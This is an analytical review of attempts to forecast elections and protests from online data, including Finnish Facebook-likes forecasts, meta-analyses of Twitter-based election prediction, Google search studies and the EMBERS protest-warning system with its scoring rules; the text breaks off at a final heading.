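When a regression on Huberty's data combined each district's previous result with the candidates' shares of tweets, the tweets had a statistically significant effect, as in the work by DiGrazia and colleagues. A Republican with all the mentions could expect 5.4 points more than one with none.

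Although the effect of tweets was statistically significant, adding them reduced the typical error in predicted vote share only from 9.3 points to 9.2. Statistical significance means that an effect is probably not zero, and with hundreds of races even a small effect can be significant. For 2012, the model with tweets was clearly worse than the incumbency rule at picking winners, and a model using only past votes did nearly as well as the one with tweets. In races decided by 10 points or less, the full model was right 63% of the time in 2010 and 53% in 2012, which is close to chance. How useful the tweets appear therefore depends on which measure a researcher reports.

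The last election already accounts for most of the difference in the vote between House districts, so tweets add little. Within one state during one campaign, by contrast, party loyalty barely changes, and the polls often move from day to day because of news that people are tweeting about. Tweets can help there because the baseline consists of polls that are several days old.

The time between training and use also matters. Beauchamp's model was used within days of training, and Huberty's two years later. In districts held by Democrats in 2010, the median Democratic candidate in Huberty's data had 123 tweets and the median Republican 91. In 2012 the figures were 585 and 164. Some of that change was political, since 2010 was an exceptionally good year for Republican challengers, and some came from the growth of Twitter and new district boundaries. A forecaster in October 2012 could not separate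 these causes until the results came in.

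## Forecasts published before three Finnish elections, 2015 to 2023

Huberty published forecasts before one election, but a project in Finland did so before three in a row, and some of its errors recurred. Tapio Vepsäläinen's 2025 dissertation, *Forecasting Future Events with Publicly Accessible Online Data*, describes the forecasts, which the University of Turku put on its website before the parliamentary elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023. The first two treated likes on candidates' Facebook pages as votes. The third applied machine learning to past votes, campaign budgets, political experience and social media data.

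The forecasts' mean absolute error for the parties' vote shares fell from 4.81 percentage points in 2015 to 3.21 in the next election and 1.62 in 2023. The average of the 2023 polls had an error of 0.71 points.

### How votes become seats

Finnish voters must vote for an individual candidate and cannot vote for a party alone. More than 2,000 candidates compete for 200 seats in 13 districts. Each district divides its seats among the parties by the d'Hondt method. Each party's most popular candidate gets a score equal to all the votes for the party in that district, the second gets half, the third gets a third, and so on. The candidates with the highest scores win the seats.

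Suppose a district has four seats, and party A's candidates receive 12,000 votes in total while party B's receive 7,000. Party A's scores are 12,000, 6,000 and 4,000, and party B's are 7,000 and 3,500, so party A wins three seats and party B one. Party A's third candidate wins a seat even with 900 personal votes, while party B's second candidate loses with 3,000. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the party totals in each district and the order of the candidates within each party.

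### Counting likes as votes

To forecast the 2015 election, Vepsäläinen counted each like as one vote and applied the d'Hondt method to the totals. The data covered the pages of 1,126 of the 2,146 candidates, and Vepsäläinen assumed that the other candidates would lose.

The forecast gave the Greens 19.5% of the vote, but they won 8.5%. It gave the Centre Party 11.1%, but the party won the election with 21.1%. It correctly predicted 86 of the 200 winning candidates. Of the 114 it missed, 69 had pages with too few likes and 45 had no page in the data.

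After the election, *Facebook likes and public opinion* (Vepsäläinen, Li and Suomi, 2017) examined how well likes could predict the result. According to Vepsäläinen's summary, candidates with more likes were significantly more likely to win, but the forecast did worse than assuming that every incumbent who stood again would keep their seat. Of the 167 incumbents who stood, 127 won, so the incumbency rule would have been correct for 76% of the people it named, compared with 43% for the likes.

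Two of the published figures for 2015 look wrong, including the mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.81 points. The results table has nine rows, eight for parties and one for "others", and the errors add up to 48.1 points, which gives an MAE of 5.34. Dividing by ten gives the published figure, so the calculation probably counted one row too many, perhaps because the 2019 table has ten rows. With the corrected MAE, the 2015 forecast is less accurate than reported and the later improvement is larger.

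The dissertation also gives two counts of the winners predicted correctly in 2015, 86 in the main results and 92 in a comparison with 2019. The 86 is more believable because it adds up to 200 predictions with the 114 wrong ones, and to 200 members with the 69 and 45 missed winners. The 92 may be the score that the 2019 method would have given on the 2015 data, but that is a guess.

In 2019 Vepsäläinen dropped the d'Hondt step, ranked the candidates by their number of likes and predicted that the top 200 would win. Of these, 105 won, and the MAE was 3.21 points. Vepsäläinen took the improvement as a sign that likes had become more relevant to forecasting. But the method had also changed, the data covered 61% of candidates instead of 52%, and the project collected the counts ten days before the vote instead of about a month before.

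In 2019, likes were still less accurate than simple baselines. The incumbency rule would have correctly predicted about 126 winners, 21 more than likes did. Predicting that each party would repeat its 2015 vote share would have given an MAE of 1.85 points across the eight main parties, compared with 3.83 for likes.

### The 2023 model

The third forecast changed both the data and the method. Vepsäläinen (2026), in *Candidate vote prediction in open-list systems*, describes a model that first predicts each candidate's personal votes and then applies the d'Hondt method to predict who will win seats. It uses eleven facts about each candidate:

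- votes in the last parliamentary, municipal and European elections
- the party's share of the vote in the same district last time
- campaign budget, on a scale from 1 to 5
- political experience, a score from 0 to 8 that counts offices held and elections contested
- Facebook likes and Twitter followers
- age, sex and position on the ballot

Of the model's inputs, only the likes and followers are online behaviour data. Candidates reported their budgets in a questionnaire that Yle, the public broadcaster, runs to help voters compare candidates. Where a budget was missing, the model used an average for the same party and district. Vepsäläinen left out opinion polls so that the model could be fairly compared with them.

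The model used XGBoost, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The trees allow the effect of one variable to depend on another. For example, likes can count for more when a candidate has never held office. Vepsäläinen trained the model on the 2015 and 2019 elections.

The forecast published before the vote correctly predicted 150 of the 200 winners. The dissertation reports 151, which comes from a version that Vepsäläinen refined after the election by correcting mislabelled campaign budgets and adding the ballot position. The mean absolute error of 1.62 points appears alongside the 151, so it may also come from the refined version. The two versions performed almost identically.

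The model correctly named 151 of the 200 winners, a precision of 75.5%. Its accuracy across all 2,424 candidates was 96%, but predicting that every candidate would lose would have been 92% accurate.

The table compares the three forecasts with simple baselines. Its party-share errors cover the same eight parties each time, so they differ from the published averages, which include smaller groups.

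| | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published MAE (points) | 4.81 | 3.21 | 1.62 |
| MAE, eight main parties | 5.74 | 3.83 | 1.82 |
| Repeating the previous result, eight main parties | not available | 1.85 | 2.16 |
| Winners named correctly | 86 | 105 | 151 |
| Incumbents who won again | 127 | 126 | about 137 |

In 2023 the forecast beat both baselines for the first time, though not by much. It was about a third of a point closer to the outcome than a repeat of the 2019 result would have been. The polling average was far more accurate than either, with an error of 0.76 points for the same eight parties.

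The number of incumbents re-elected in 2023 is uncertain. Vepsäläinen reports that 31 members lost and 32 retired, which leaves 137, but the count of new members in the same passage implies only 118. With either figure, the model correctly predicted more winners than the incumbency rule did. But the rule covers only the 170 or so members who stood again, and about four in five of them won, a better hit rate than the model's. A stricter baseline would also fill the remaining seats, for example with the challengers who had the most votes in the previous election.

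The model correctly put the National Coalition first but placed the Social Democrats ahead of the Finns Party, which came second. The polls ranked all three correctly. Vepsäläinen concludes that the model is less useful in practice than polls. The model's main advantage is that it forecasts results for every candidate, whereas Finnish polls typically measure only support for parties.

### The same parties, the same errors

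The forecasts missed in the same direction for several parties every time. The table shows the predicted share minus the actual share, in points.

| Party | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +11.0 | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Left Alliance | +6.2 | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| National Coalition | +4.9 | +1.3 | −1.1 |
| Christian Democrats | +1.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Swedish People's Party | +0.4 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
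| Social Democrats | −1.3 | −4.4 | −2.8 |
| Centre Party | −10.0 | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Finns Party | −10.6 | −6.0 | −3.6 |

All three forecasts overestimated the Greens and the Left Alliance and underestimated the Finns Party and the Social Democrats. In the first two elections, the most likely reason is that people who like politicians' pages are not representative of voters. The Greens, for instance, attract young, urban and well-educated people.

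The bias always had the same direction, but it would still have been hard to correct. If Vepsäläinen had subtracted each party's 2015 error from its 2019 forecast, the MAE for the eight parties would have fallen only from 3.8 points to 3.4, still nearly twice the error from repeating the previous result. The correction would have overshot badly for the Centre Party, whose error shrank from 10 points to 3 between the two elections, while the error for the Social Democrats more than tripled.

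The errors in 2023 may have a different cause, because the model no longer depended mainly on likes. The Greens' vote fell from 11.5% in 2019 to 7.0%, but the forecast was 10.6%. A model that learns mostly from past votes will overestimate a party in decline and underestimate one that is growing. This explains part of the error for the Finns Party, which rose from 17.5% to 20.1%. But the forecast of 16.5% was below even the party's previous result, so something else in the data must have lowered the estimate, possibly the party's weak showing on social media. The polls also overestimated the Greens, by 1.7 points, and the Left Alliance, by 1.4.

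### How much did social media contribute?

Between the 2019 and 2023 forecasts, Vepsäläinen added nine kinds of ordinary candidate data, Twitter followers and a machine-learning algorithm at the same time, so the improvement could in principle have come from any of them.

After the 2023 election, Vepsäläinen compared how eight algorithms would have forecast it, and the choice of algorithm made little difference. Between 72% and 76% of the predicted winners were elected, or about 144 to 151 of the 200. Ordinary linear regression scored 75% and missed each candidate's vote by an average of 642 votes, while XGBoost scored 76% and missed by 645. A method that predicts from the most similar past candidates had the smallest average error, 591 votes, but picked slightly fewer winners than XGBoost. Vepsäläinen concluded that better data would improve the forecasts more than a better algorithm.

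Comparing the eight methods cannot show which data mattered, since they all used the same kinds of information, but the correlations give some indication. Vepsäläinen ranked candidates by each fact and measured how closely that ranking matched their ranking by votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Fact about the candidate | Kendall's tau with votes |
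|---|---|
| Votes in the last parliamentary election | 0.71 |
| Facebook likes | 0.50 |
| Campaign budget | 0.50 |
| Political experience | 0.44 |
| Twitter followers | 0.43 |
| Party's previous share in the district | 0.37 |
| Sex | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.01 |

Past votes were clearly the best single predictor, and likes did no better than a rough, self-reported budget category. Likes also correlated with past votes (0.47), experience (0.42) and Twitter followers (0.59). Candidates who did well last time tend to have many likes already, so likes add less to the model than one would expect from the figure of 0.50.

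Vepsäläinen also used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction among the model's inputs, and concluded that all of them had some predictive value. SHAP shows how much the model relied on an input, not how much accuracy it would lose without it. A model without likes could put more weight on followers or past votes and perhaps do almost as well. The direct test is to refit the model without the two social media counts and see how many winners it predicts correctly. Vepsäläinen has published the code and data, so anyone can run it.

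The other evidence suggests that most of the gain came from ordinary candidate data. A forecast from likes alone identified 105 winners in 2019, fewer than the incumbency rule. The data on likes covered a smaller share of candidates in 2023 than in 2019, while the data on past elections, money and experience grew.

Social media data probably helped most with newcomers. Only 29% of the 2023 candidates had votes from the previous parliamentary election, and 57% had votes from the last municipal elections. The model had no such record for the others. In the 2019 data, Vepsäläinen found that likes were a better predictor than Twitter followers and that social media counts mattered more for candidates with little political experience. Likes may be one of the few available signs of a newcomer's support, while for a sitting member they mostly duplicate information from the last election.

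### Losing access to the data

The project had to count likes in a new way at every election. In 2015 Vepsäläinen looked up each candidate's page by hand and then requested the counts through Facebook's API, an interface that lets programs collect data directly. Facebook restricted this access in 2018, so for the 2019 election Vepsäläinen wrote programs that read the counts from candidates' public pages. Follower counts still came from Twitter's API.

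By 2023 the page-reading programs no longer worked, and Twitter had restricted its API after a change of ownership, so Vepsäläinen used Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A program searched for each candidate's name, party and account, then picked out the number next to "likes" or "followers" in the results. Some accounts belonged to the wrong person, so Vepsäläinen checked by hand any candidate whose likes, followers and past votes were very inconsistent with each other.

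| | 2015 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of Facebook likes | Facebook's API | Public pages | Bing search results |
| Candidates with a Facebook count | 52% | 61% | 50% |
| Source of Twitter followers | Partial data, gathered later | Twitter's API | Bing search results |
| Candidates with a Twitter count | 2% | 59% | 43% |

In 2023, Vepsäläinen could not get social media data for low-profile candidates, so the gaps were not random. A missing count in the 2019 data usually meant that the search had found no page or account, but in 2023 it could also mean that Bing had not returned the number. The model was trained on the earlier data and then applied to the 2023 data.

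Some of the data also cannot be recovered. The only 2015 Twitter follower counts Vepsäläinen could get came from another researcher and covered about 50 of the most-followed candidates. In practice, the weight the model gave to Twitter followers was therefore based on a single election.

Campaign budget data also became less complete. The share of candidates who reported a budget to Yle fell from 92% in 2019 to 61% in 2023, for reasons Vepsäläinen could not establish. Official records were much more dependable. For each election, the Ministry of Justice published the list of candidates about a month before the vote, and Statistics Finland supplied past results as ordinary data files. Anyone who repeats the forecast for the next election, due in 2027, should be able to download those records again but may well need a fourth method of counting likes.

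## Accuracy across published election studies

Vepsäläinen's Finnish forecasts went online before each vote, so the poor ones are as easy to find as the good ones. Most researchers write up their predictions after the election, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts they abandoned. In several reviews, researchers have tried to estimate from the published studies how accurate these methods are in general.

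### The first 14 attempts

Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis, published in a journal in 2013, covered 14 attempts to predict an election from tweets, of which seven succeeded. One success was the German tweet count by Tumasjan and colleagues. The other six came from Metaxas and colleagues, who tested two methods on six Senate races. Each method picked three winners, and the researchers concluded that the methods did no better than chance.

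Gayo-Avello also compared the methods with the baseline of repeating the previous result. The table gives the mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Election | Repeating the previous result | Counting tweets | Sentiment of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (selected states) | 5.86 | 15.87 | 13.10 |
| Germany, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 | not tested |
| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.85 | 17.12 | 7.58 |
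| Ireland, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 | 3.67 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 | not tested |
| Dutch senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Counting tweets beat the baseline in three of the six elections. Sentiment analysis beat it in three of four, but two of those results relied on opinion polls. The Irish researchers trained their method on poll data. The Dutch researchers used polls to correct for the political leanings of Twitter users, but still did worse than a plain count of tweets. The third result was for the set of Senate races, where the sentiment software labelled tweets hardly better than chance.

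On election day in 2008, a website called TwitVote asked people to declare their vote in a tweet. This gave Gayo-Avello an unusually direct way to check sentiment analysis, by comparing the software's labels with the votes users declared. Of the users the software labelled Obama supporters, 88.8% had declared a vote for him. For John McCain, the figure was 17.7%. The method was introduced with the expectation that its mistakes would cancel out over many tweets, but they can't if the software makes far more of them for one candidate. Weighting users by age reduced the prediction error only from 13.10 points to 11.61, still about twice the baseline's.

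### Averages from 74 studies

Skoric, Liu and Jaidka (2020), in *Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data*, pooled 74 published studies. They separated sentiment analysis from methods that use structural features, such as the amount of activity around a candidate or the connections between accounts. They also separated software that looks up words in a fixed list from software that learns to recognise sentiment from labelled examples.

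| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Estimates | R² | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list sentiment | 6.4 | 30 | 0.69 | 14 |
| Structural features | 5.0 | 103 | 0.62 | 114 |
| Word-list sentiment and structural features | 4.8 | 5 | 0.61 | 22 |
| Machine-learned sentiment | 3.6 | 74 | 0.41 | 51 |
| Machine-learned sentiment and structural features | 2.1 | 20 | 0.82 | 4 |

On average, the predictions were less accurate than the usual standard for surveys. Combining machine-learned sentiment with structural features gave the smallest error and the highest R². Word lists had the largest error but the second-highest R², while machine-learned sentiment alone had the second-smallest error but the lowest R².

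R² and average error can rank forecasts differently, partly because R² depends on how much the outcomes vary. Suppose the vote in House districts typically differs from the average by 15 points, and a forecast typically misses by 5. Its R² is 1 − 5²/15², or 0.89. Now suppose a single candidate's poll rating typically differs from its average by 2 points, and a forecast of it typically misses by 2. Its R² is 1 − 2²/2², or zero, although its misses are much smaller. Similarly, Skoric and colleagues found that predictions of support in polls had a smaller average error than predictions of vote share (3.9 points against 4.8) but also a lower R² (0.51 against 0.60).

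The two columns also average different sets of estimates. The combined method's error of 2.1 points comes from 20 estimates, but its R² of 0.82 comes from only four. An R² calculated by squaring a correlation is unaffected by constant errors.

The averages are also less precise than they look. The spread Skoric and colleagues report for each average shrinks as the number of estimates grows, at a rate that implies individual estimates typically lay about 4 points from their group's average. With that much spread, the gap between 2.1 points for the combined method and 3.6 for machine-learned sentiment alone could be chance. The 2.8-point gap between machine-learned sentiment and word lists is less likely to be chance, although many estimates come from the same studies and so aren't independent.

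The groups with the fewest estimates have the most extreme average errors. The average is 1.4 points for the three estimates from blogs, 9.9 for the three from YouTube and 0.8 for the two that combine several platforms. Average errors vary much less by political system, at 4.9 points in full democracies, 4.1 in flawed democracies and 4.6 in partly authoritarian regimes.

In an earlier version of the review, *Social Media and Electoral Predictions*, the same researchers noted that studies had rarely checked their predictions against other data. Brito, Silva-Filho and Adeodato (2021) reviewed work from 2008 to 2019 in *A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data*. They found that the most common approach, counting tweets and analysing their sentiment, had little success, and that regressions trained on polls did better. These regressions already contain the information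 in the polls, so the fair test is whether they beat the polls alone.

*From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (2026) reviews 80 studies published from 2020 to 2025 that met its quality criteria. Twitter was still the main source, and sentiment analysis was the most common technique. The studies came mostly from a few countries, and the field still had no standard way of validating predictions. In 2012, Gayo-Avello had asked researchers to use credible baselines and to justify the dates and parties they chose.

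### How selection flatters the averages

Suppose ten teams apply the same method to ten elections and miss by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points, an average of 5.5. If only the teams that missed by less than 4 points publish, the average published error is 2, and even a reviewer who finds every published paper will underestimate the method's error.

Selection also happens within a study. In Jungherr and colleagues' German data, the seven collection periods gave an average error of about 2.1 points, and the best gave 1.5. A team that tried all seven after the election and reported only the best would understate its typical error by about a quarter. A team that publishes its forecast before the vote can't select results in either way, because it doesn't yet know which version will do well.

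Gayo-Avello called the disappearance of failed attempts a "file drawer" effect. He thought it led readers to expect success and made researchers whose results were negative explain why they disagreed with everyone else. In a survey of the field, he also complained that many recent papers cited only the studies that supported prediction from Twitter.

Selection probably doesn't affect all methods equally. A team that counts tweets can vary the dates, parties and keywords, while a team that combines machine-learned sentiment with structural features can also vary the training data, algorithm and choice of features. The second team therefore has more chances to find a version that fits a known result, which may account for some of the combined method's lead in Skoric and colleagues' table. Estimating how much would require knowing how many versions each team tried. Standard reporting, which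 Skoric and colleagues recommend, would make published studies easier to compare but would not reveal the results of unpublished ones.

### Google searches in four German elections

One way to reduce this problem is to publish the results of every version. Behnert and Lajic (2022), in *Can Google Data predict election results in Germany's multi-party system?*, began a project that eventually did this for one important choice, the dates. Their description calls the September 2021 election "upcoming", although the project's public record dates from 2022. The team downloaded the search data in December 2022 and acknowledged in the finished study, published in 2024, that it had not forecast the results, because the elections had already happened.

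The basic prediction uses each party's share of searches for the main parties and their leading candidates, much as Twitter-based predictions use counts of party mentions.

The team calculated this for the elections of 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, using 1,200 collection periods for each. The periods lasted 7 to 91 days and ended 1 to 150 days before the vote. The team also made two corrected versions. One multiplied each party's search share by the ratio of its votes to its searches at the previous election, and the other by the ratio of its poll rating to its searches in the preceding weeks. The benchmark was the latest poll by Infratest dimap, a large German polling company, at the same distance from the vote.

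In the comparison across elections, predictions from searches alone beat the polls in none of the periods for 2009, 66% of those for 2013, 97% for 2017 and none for 2021. The 97% is weaker evidence than it appears because the periods overlap and the predictions all concern the same result, so they amount to one success in a year when the polls did badly. Someone who had followed the method since 2013 would have seen it do well in two elections before it failed in 2021.

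Correcting the search data with previous results didn't help. In the fuller set of comparisons for 2021, searches corrected this way beat the polls in only 2 of 600 cases, compared with 35 for uncorrected searches and 147 for searches corrected with polls.

The team varied the dates systematically but chose other settings knowing the election results. It added the candidates' names to the search terms because this improved the predictions, and it chose Google's "Law & Government" category after comparing all the main categories across the same four elections. The published errors are therefore probably smaller than those a forecaster would have made with the same method.

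### Retweets and the 2020 US result

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, used a far larger dataset of about 543 million retweets and quote tweets on the 2020 presidential election, almost all of them retweets. They scored news outlets from extreme left to extreme right and gave each user the average score of the outlets they had retweeted. They then assigned users to states by the location in their profiles.

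Their simplest measure, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning users in a state, had a correlation of 0.84 with Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump. Counting states with a ratio above about 2.9 as Biden wins gave the correct winner in 46 of 50 states (92%). The researchers chose the threshold that best matched the election results. They could not have known from the tweets alone to use 2.9 instead of 1, the natural threshold if Twitter users were typical voters.

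A more detailed model was based on which kinds of users retweeted which kinds of outlets. The researchers began with 30 combinations, such as left-leaning users retweeting extreme-right outlets, and used a penalised regression like ARGO's to select the useful ones. They fitted it 10,000 times to random samples of states, and the average R² on the states left out was 0.45. The regression kept seven combinations in more than half of the runs, and a final model with those seven had an R² of 0.83 on the data used to fit it.

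This final model matched the winner in 47 of the 50 states. Only five states changed parties between 2016 and 2020, so assuming every state would vote as it had in 2016 would have been right in 45. The researchers had used the 2020 results to choose the model's seven combinations and set their weights, so the two extra states are not evidence of better forecasting. They had also used the results to exclude the five states at each end of the range of margins, and they dropped two more that had too much influence on the fit.

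The tests on omitted states are fairer, but those states voted in the same election as the others, as in Huberty's test on the 2010 House races. Li and colleagues made no forecast before the vote, and the tweets they used run to February 2021, three months after it. They call the link correlational and leave open for later work whether such patterns can predict an election.

### Dated forecasts from 2024

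Unlike most of the literature, *Predicting the winner of the US 2024 elections using trust analytics* (2024) published its forecast before the election. It named Trump as the winner on 1 November, four days before the vote. The researchers looked at how people on social media reacted to events involving the candidates, and measured how much trust or distrust they expressed in each candidate's character. The levels pointed to a tight race, so the researchers chose a winner from the ratio of trust to distrust and its changes over time. One correct call is weak evidence for the method, because a guess between two candidates is right half the time.

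Polls that users run on X, formerly Twitter, gave Trump 70% to 75% of the vote on average, according to Grabowicz in *Can election results be predicted by correcting biases in social polls*. One by Elon Musk, the platform's owner, drew more than 5 million votes and put Trump at 73.2%. Grabowicz's team estimated the demographics and party leanings of the people taking part, then adjusted the results to match the electorate. The adjusted estimates of vote share stayed close to 50% for each candidate.

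On the day of the 2024 US presidential election, Grabowicz published an estimate showing a dead heat. In a paragraph added after the vote, Grabowicz gave an estimate of 52% for Trump and 48% for Kamala Harris, based on polls from before election day, and said it was more accurate than traditional polls. That comparison used the count of 7 November, when Trump had 51.7% of the votes for the two candidates. His share fell to about 50.8% in the final count, so the estimate missed by about 1.2 points, slightly more than the dead heat did. The final averages of traditional polls had Harris ahead by about a point, so their error was similar, and one national result isn't enough to rank methods this close in accuracy.

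The adjustment still removed an error of about 20 points or more, much more than the age correction did in 2008, but it assumes that the votes come from real people with an age and a party. UMass Amherst, where Grabowicz worked at the time, reported that many votes in the 2020 polls on X were questionable and that some may have come from troll farms. In polls with such votes, Trump beat Biden by 58% to 42% on average. Matching users to the electorate corrects for a shortage of young women, for example, but may not correct for bought votes.

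Other work on recent elections appeared only after the results. *GA-S³* describes a simulated social network in which each of 51 software agents represented a state's population and reacted to the news. The simulation, whose inputs included the 2020 results, pointed to a Trump win. The paper came out in June 2025, though its text refers to the 2024 election as a future event. *Applying Google trends to analyze electoral Outcomes* compared searches in the final week before several national elections in 2024 with results that were already known.

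Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Digitalisiert politisiert polarisiert* argued that the youngest voters' behaviour in Germany's February 2025 election could have been forecast very well from how effectively the parties spread their content on Instagram and TikTok. A quarter of these voters chose the Left party, 17 points more than in 2021. The foundation made this argument after the vote and only for one age group, whose heavy use of these platforms should make it the easiest to forecast.

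In a study published in a journal in 2026, Cerina and Duch sampled accounts before the 2020 US election but had a language model label them years later. This creates a new source of error for retrospective studies, because a model trained on text written after an election may contain information about how each state voted, which can affect its labels even if all the posts date from before the vote.

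### Polls in the 2026 US midterms

The polls these methods compete with also have errors. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, Keeter (2026) compared final polling averages with nearly complete counts in 27 Senate and governor's races and in the national House vote. The polls pointed in the right direction but generally understated the Democrats' lead, especially in Texas and Georgia.

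According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, polling averages five weeks before the vote missed the margin between the two main candidates by 6.4 points in 14 competitive races. They were too favourable to Republicans by 3.8 points on average and had the winner ahead in 10 of the 14. The 6.4 is a root-mean-square error, which is never smaller than the mean absolute error.

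An error in the margin is also twice the error in each candidate's share, because each point wrongly given to one candidate is taken from the other. The polls' mean absolute error for vote shares was therefore at most about 3.2 points. In Skoric and colleagues' review, predictions of vote share had an average error of 4.8 points, and most were made by researchers who already knew the result. The elections differ too much for an exact comparison, but polls taken more than a month before the election in a difficult year had smaller errors than the average published prediction from social media.

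Verasight, which sells surveys and so had a commercial interest in the result, collected these figures to test language models as a substitute for respondents. The researchers created 1,000 imaginary voters for each state, matched to the population and to the 2024 vote, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how likely each was to vote for each candidate. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the model could not have learned the results in training. The simulated margins were off by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for the polling averages, and the simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners, against 10 for the polls. Its margins were also 5.7 points too Republican on average. Without that shared error, the misses would have been about 6.0 points, against 5.2 for the polls. The model generally got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small, and it did worst with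 young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. With only 14 races, the gap in accuracy could partly be chance, and the researchers used preliminary counts from two days after the vote.

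## EMBERS and the forecasting of protests in Latin America

EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) was a system for forecasting protests and other upheavals. It was tested more strictly than nearly all the election studies, in which the researchers who made the predictions also chose how to score them. From November 2012 EMBERS automatically emailed dated warnings to the US agency that paid for it, and an independent organisation compared them with newspaper reports. Protests also provide far more outcomes to test forecasts against than elections do, with hundreds every month across the ten countries EMBERS covered.

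### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced its Open Source Indicators programme in August 2011. "Open source" here means publicly available data, such as news, tweets, web searches and exchange rates. Three teams competed, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN Technologies and Virginia Tech, according to IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*. Virginia Tech's team built EMBERS on a contract worth more than $15 million and won the tournament in March 2014, according to the university's flyer for the project, *EMBERS*.

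EMBERS covered Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. Each warning gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest (students or teachers, for example), the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. The warnings were scored against a monthly list of protests that analysts at the MITRE corporation compiled from newspapers. The Virginia Tech team had no part in compiling it, and IARPA set the scoring rules.

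### Five models

Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, describe five models that worked separately and shared some of their data.

The planned-protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for announcements, using phrases such as "plan to strike" in several languages. It kept a match only if the same sentence mentioned a future date. Software converted expressions like "tomorrow" into calendar dates. The model used only tweets with at least 20 retweets.

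The expanding keyword search used only tweets. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that contained them, added other words that stood out in those tweets, and searched again. The list usually settled after three to five rounds. The program then looked for clusters of matching tweets in particular places. In Venezuela in 2014, this method picked up protests about a shortage of toilet paper, a topic unlikely to be on a fixed list of keywords.

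Like ARGO, the volume model was a regression with a penalty that dropped weak variables. Its inputs included daily counts of protest-related words in tweets, news and blogs, the exchange rate, the number of people using Tor (a network that hides users' identity and location), and two databases of political events extracted from news reports.

The cascade model measured how a topic spread on Twitter. When someone posted about a topic and a follower soon posted about it too, the model linked the two posts, then checked the follower's followers, and continued until nobody else joined in time. A regression used the size and duration of these chains to estimate the chance of a protest on that topic the next day. *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.

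The past-rates model used no online data. It took MITRE's list for the latest three months, found every combination of place, reason, type of protester and day of the week that had occurred at least twice, and predicted that it would occur again. It sent these warnings two weeks ahead.

A final program merged duplicate warnings, filled in missing details with the most likely values from past protests, and held back warnings with low predicted quality scores. Holding these back could raise the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2 out of 4, with some loss of recall.

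### How the scoring worked

The quality score had four parts, each worth up to one point:

quality = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

The date score was 1 for the right day and fell by a seventh for each day of error. The location score depended either on whether the country, state and city matched or on the distance to the actual protest, with no credit beyond 300 km. The event-type score gave a third of a point each for predicting civil unrest, the reason for it and whether it was violent. The population score was 1 if the warning named the right kind of protester and 0 otherwise.

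Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, work through an example from Brazil.

| | Warning | Protest in MITRE's list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March 2013 | 8 March 2013 | 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba, Paraná | Matinhos, Paraná, 84.5 km away | 0.72 |
| Reason and type | Employment and wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.66 |
| Protesters | Education | Education | 1.00 |
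| Total | | | 3.09 |

This warning scored above the first-year target of 3.0, but a protest about pay in Curitiba and one about housing in a nearby town two days earlier may well be different events. The score measures how closely a warning resembles a protest that happened, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the warning predicted that protest.

To score the warnings, a program matched them to actual protests. A warning could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, provided it arrived before the first news report of the protest. An optional, stricter rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. The program chose the one-to-one matching with the highest total quality. Unmatched warnings lowered precision, and unmatched protests lowered recall.

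The matching rule is easy to satisfy in a country with many protests. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give results by country for one month. In six of the ten countries every protest had a matching warning, and in a seventh, Paraguay, every warning had a matching protest. In Brazil the recall was 1.0 and the precision 0.45, so EMBERS had sent a little over two warnings for each protest on the list. This pattern suggests that protests and warnings went unmatched mostly because there were more of one than the other, and seldom because a warning was wrong. Precision and recall therefore depended heavily on whether EMBERS sent roughly the right number of warnings.

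### What lead time measured

IARPA's stated aim was to "anticipate the news", and Matheny (2011), in *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Proposers' Day Briefing*, told bidders that lead time would be measured from the warning to the earliest report by a major news source, "not necessarily time of event". If people march on Friday, EMBERS sends its warning on Saturday and a major newspaper first reports the march on Sunday, the lead time is one day, even though the warning came after the march.

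The warning in the Brazilian example went out on 3 March, the protest took place on 8 March and the first report appeared on 9 March. The lead time, counted to the first report, was six days, but the warning came only five days before the protest. The published averages don't separate the time between warning and protest from the delay in reporting. Newspapers probably report most protests within a day or two, so the delay should account for only a small part of an average lead time above a week.

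The past-rates model also inflated the average lead time. Predicting that a common kind of protest will recur in two weeks takes no knowledge of the future, but the forecast is credited with a long lead time whenever such a protest does recur. Press coverage dropped the distinction between the event and the report. Goodman wrote in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* that 80% to 90% of the forecasts were accurate and arrived an average of seven days before the event.

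### Targets and results

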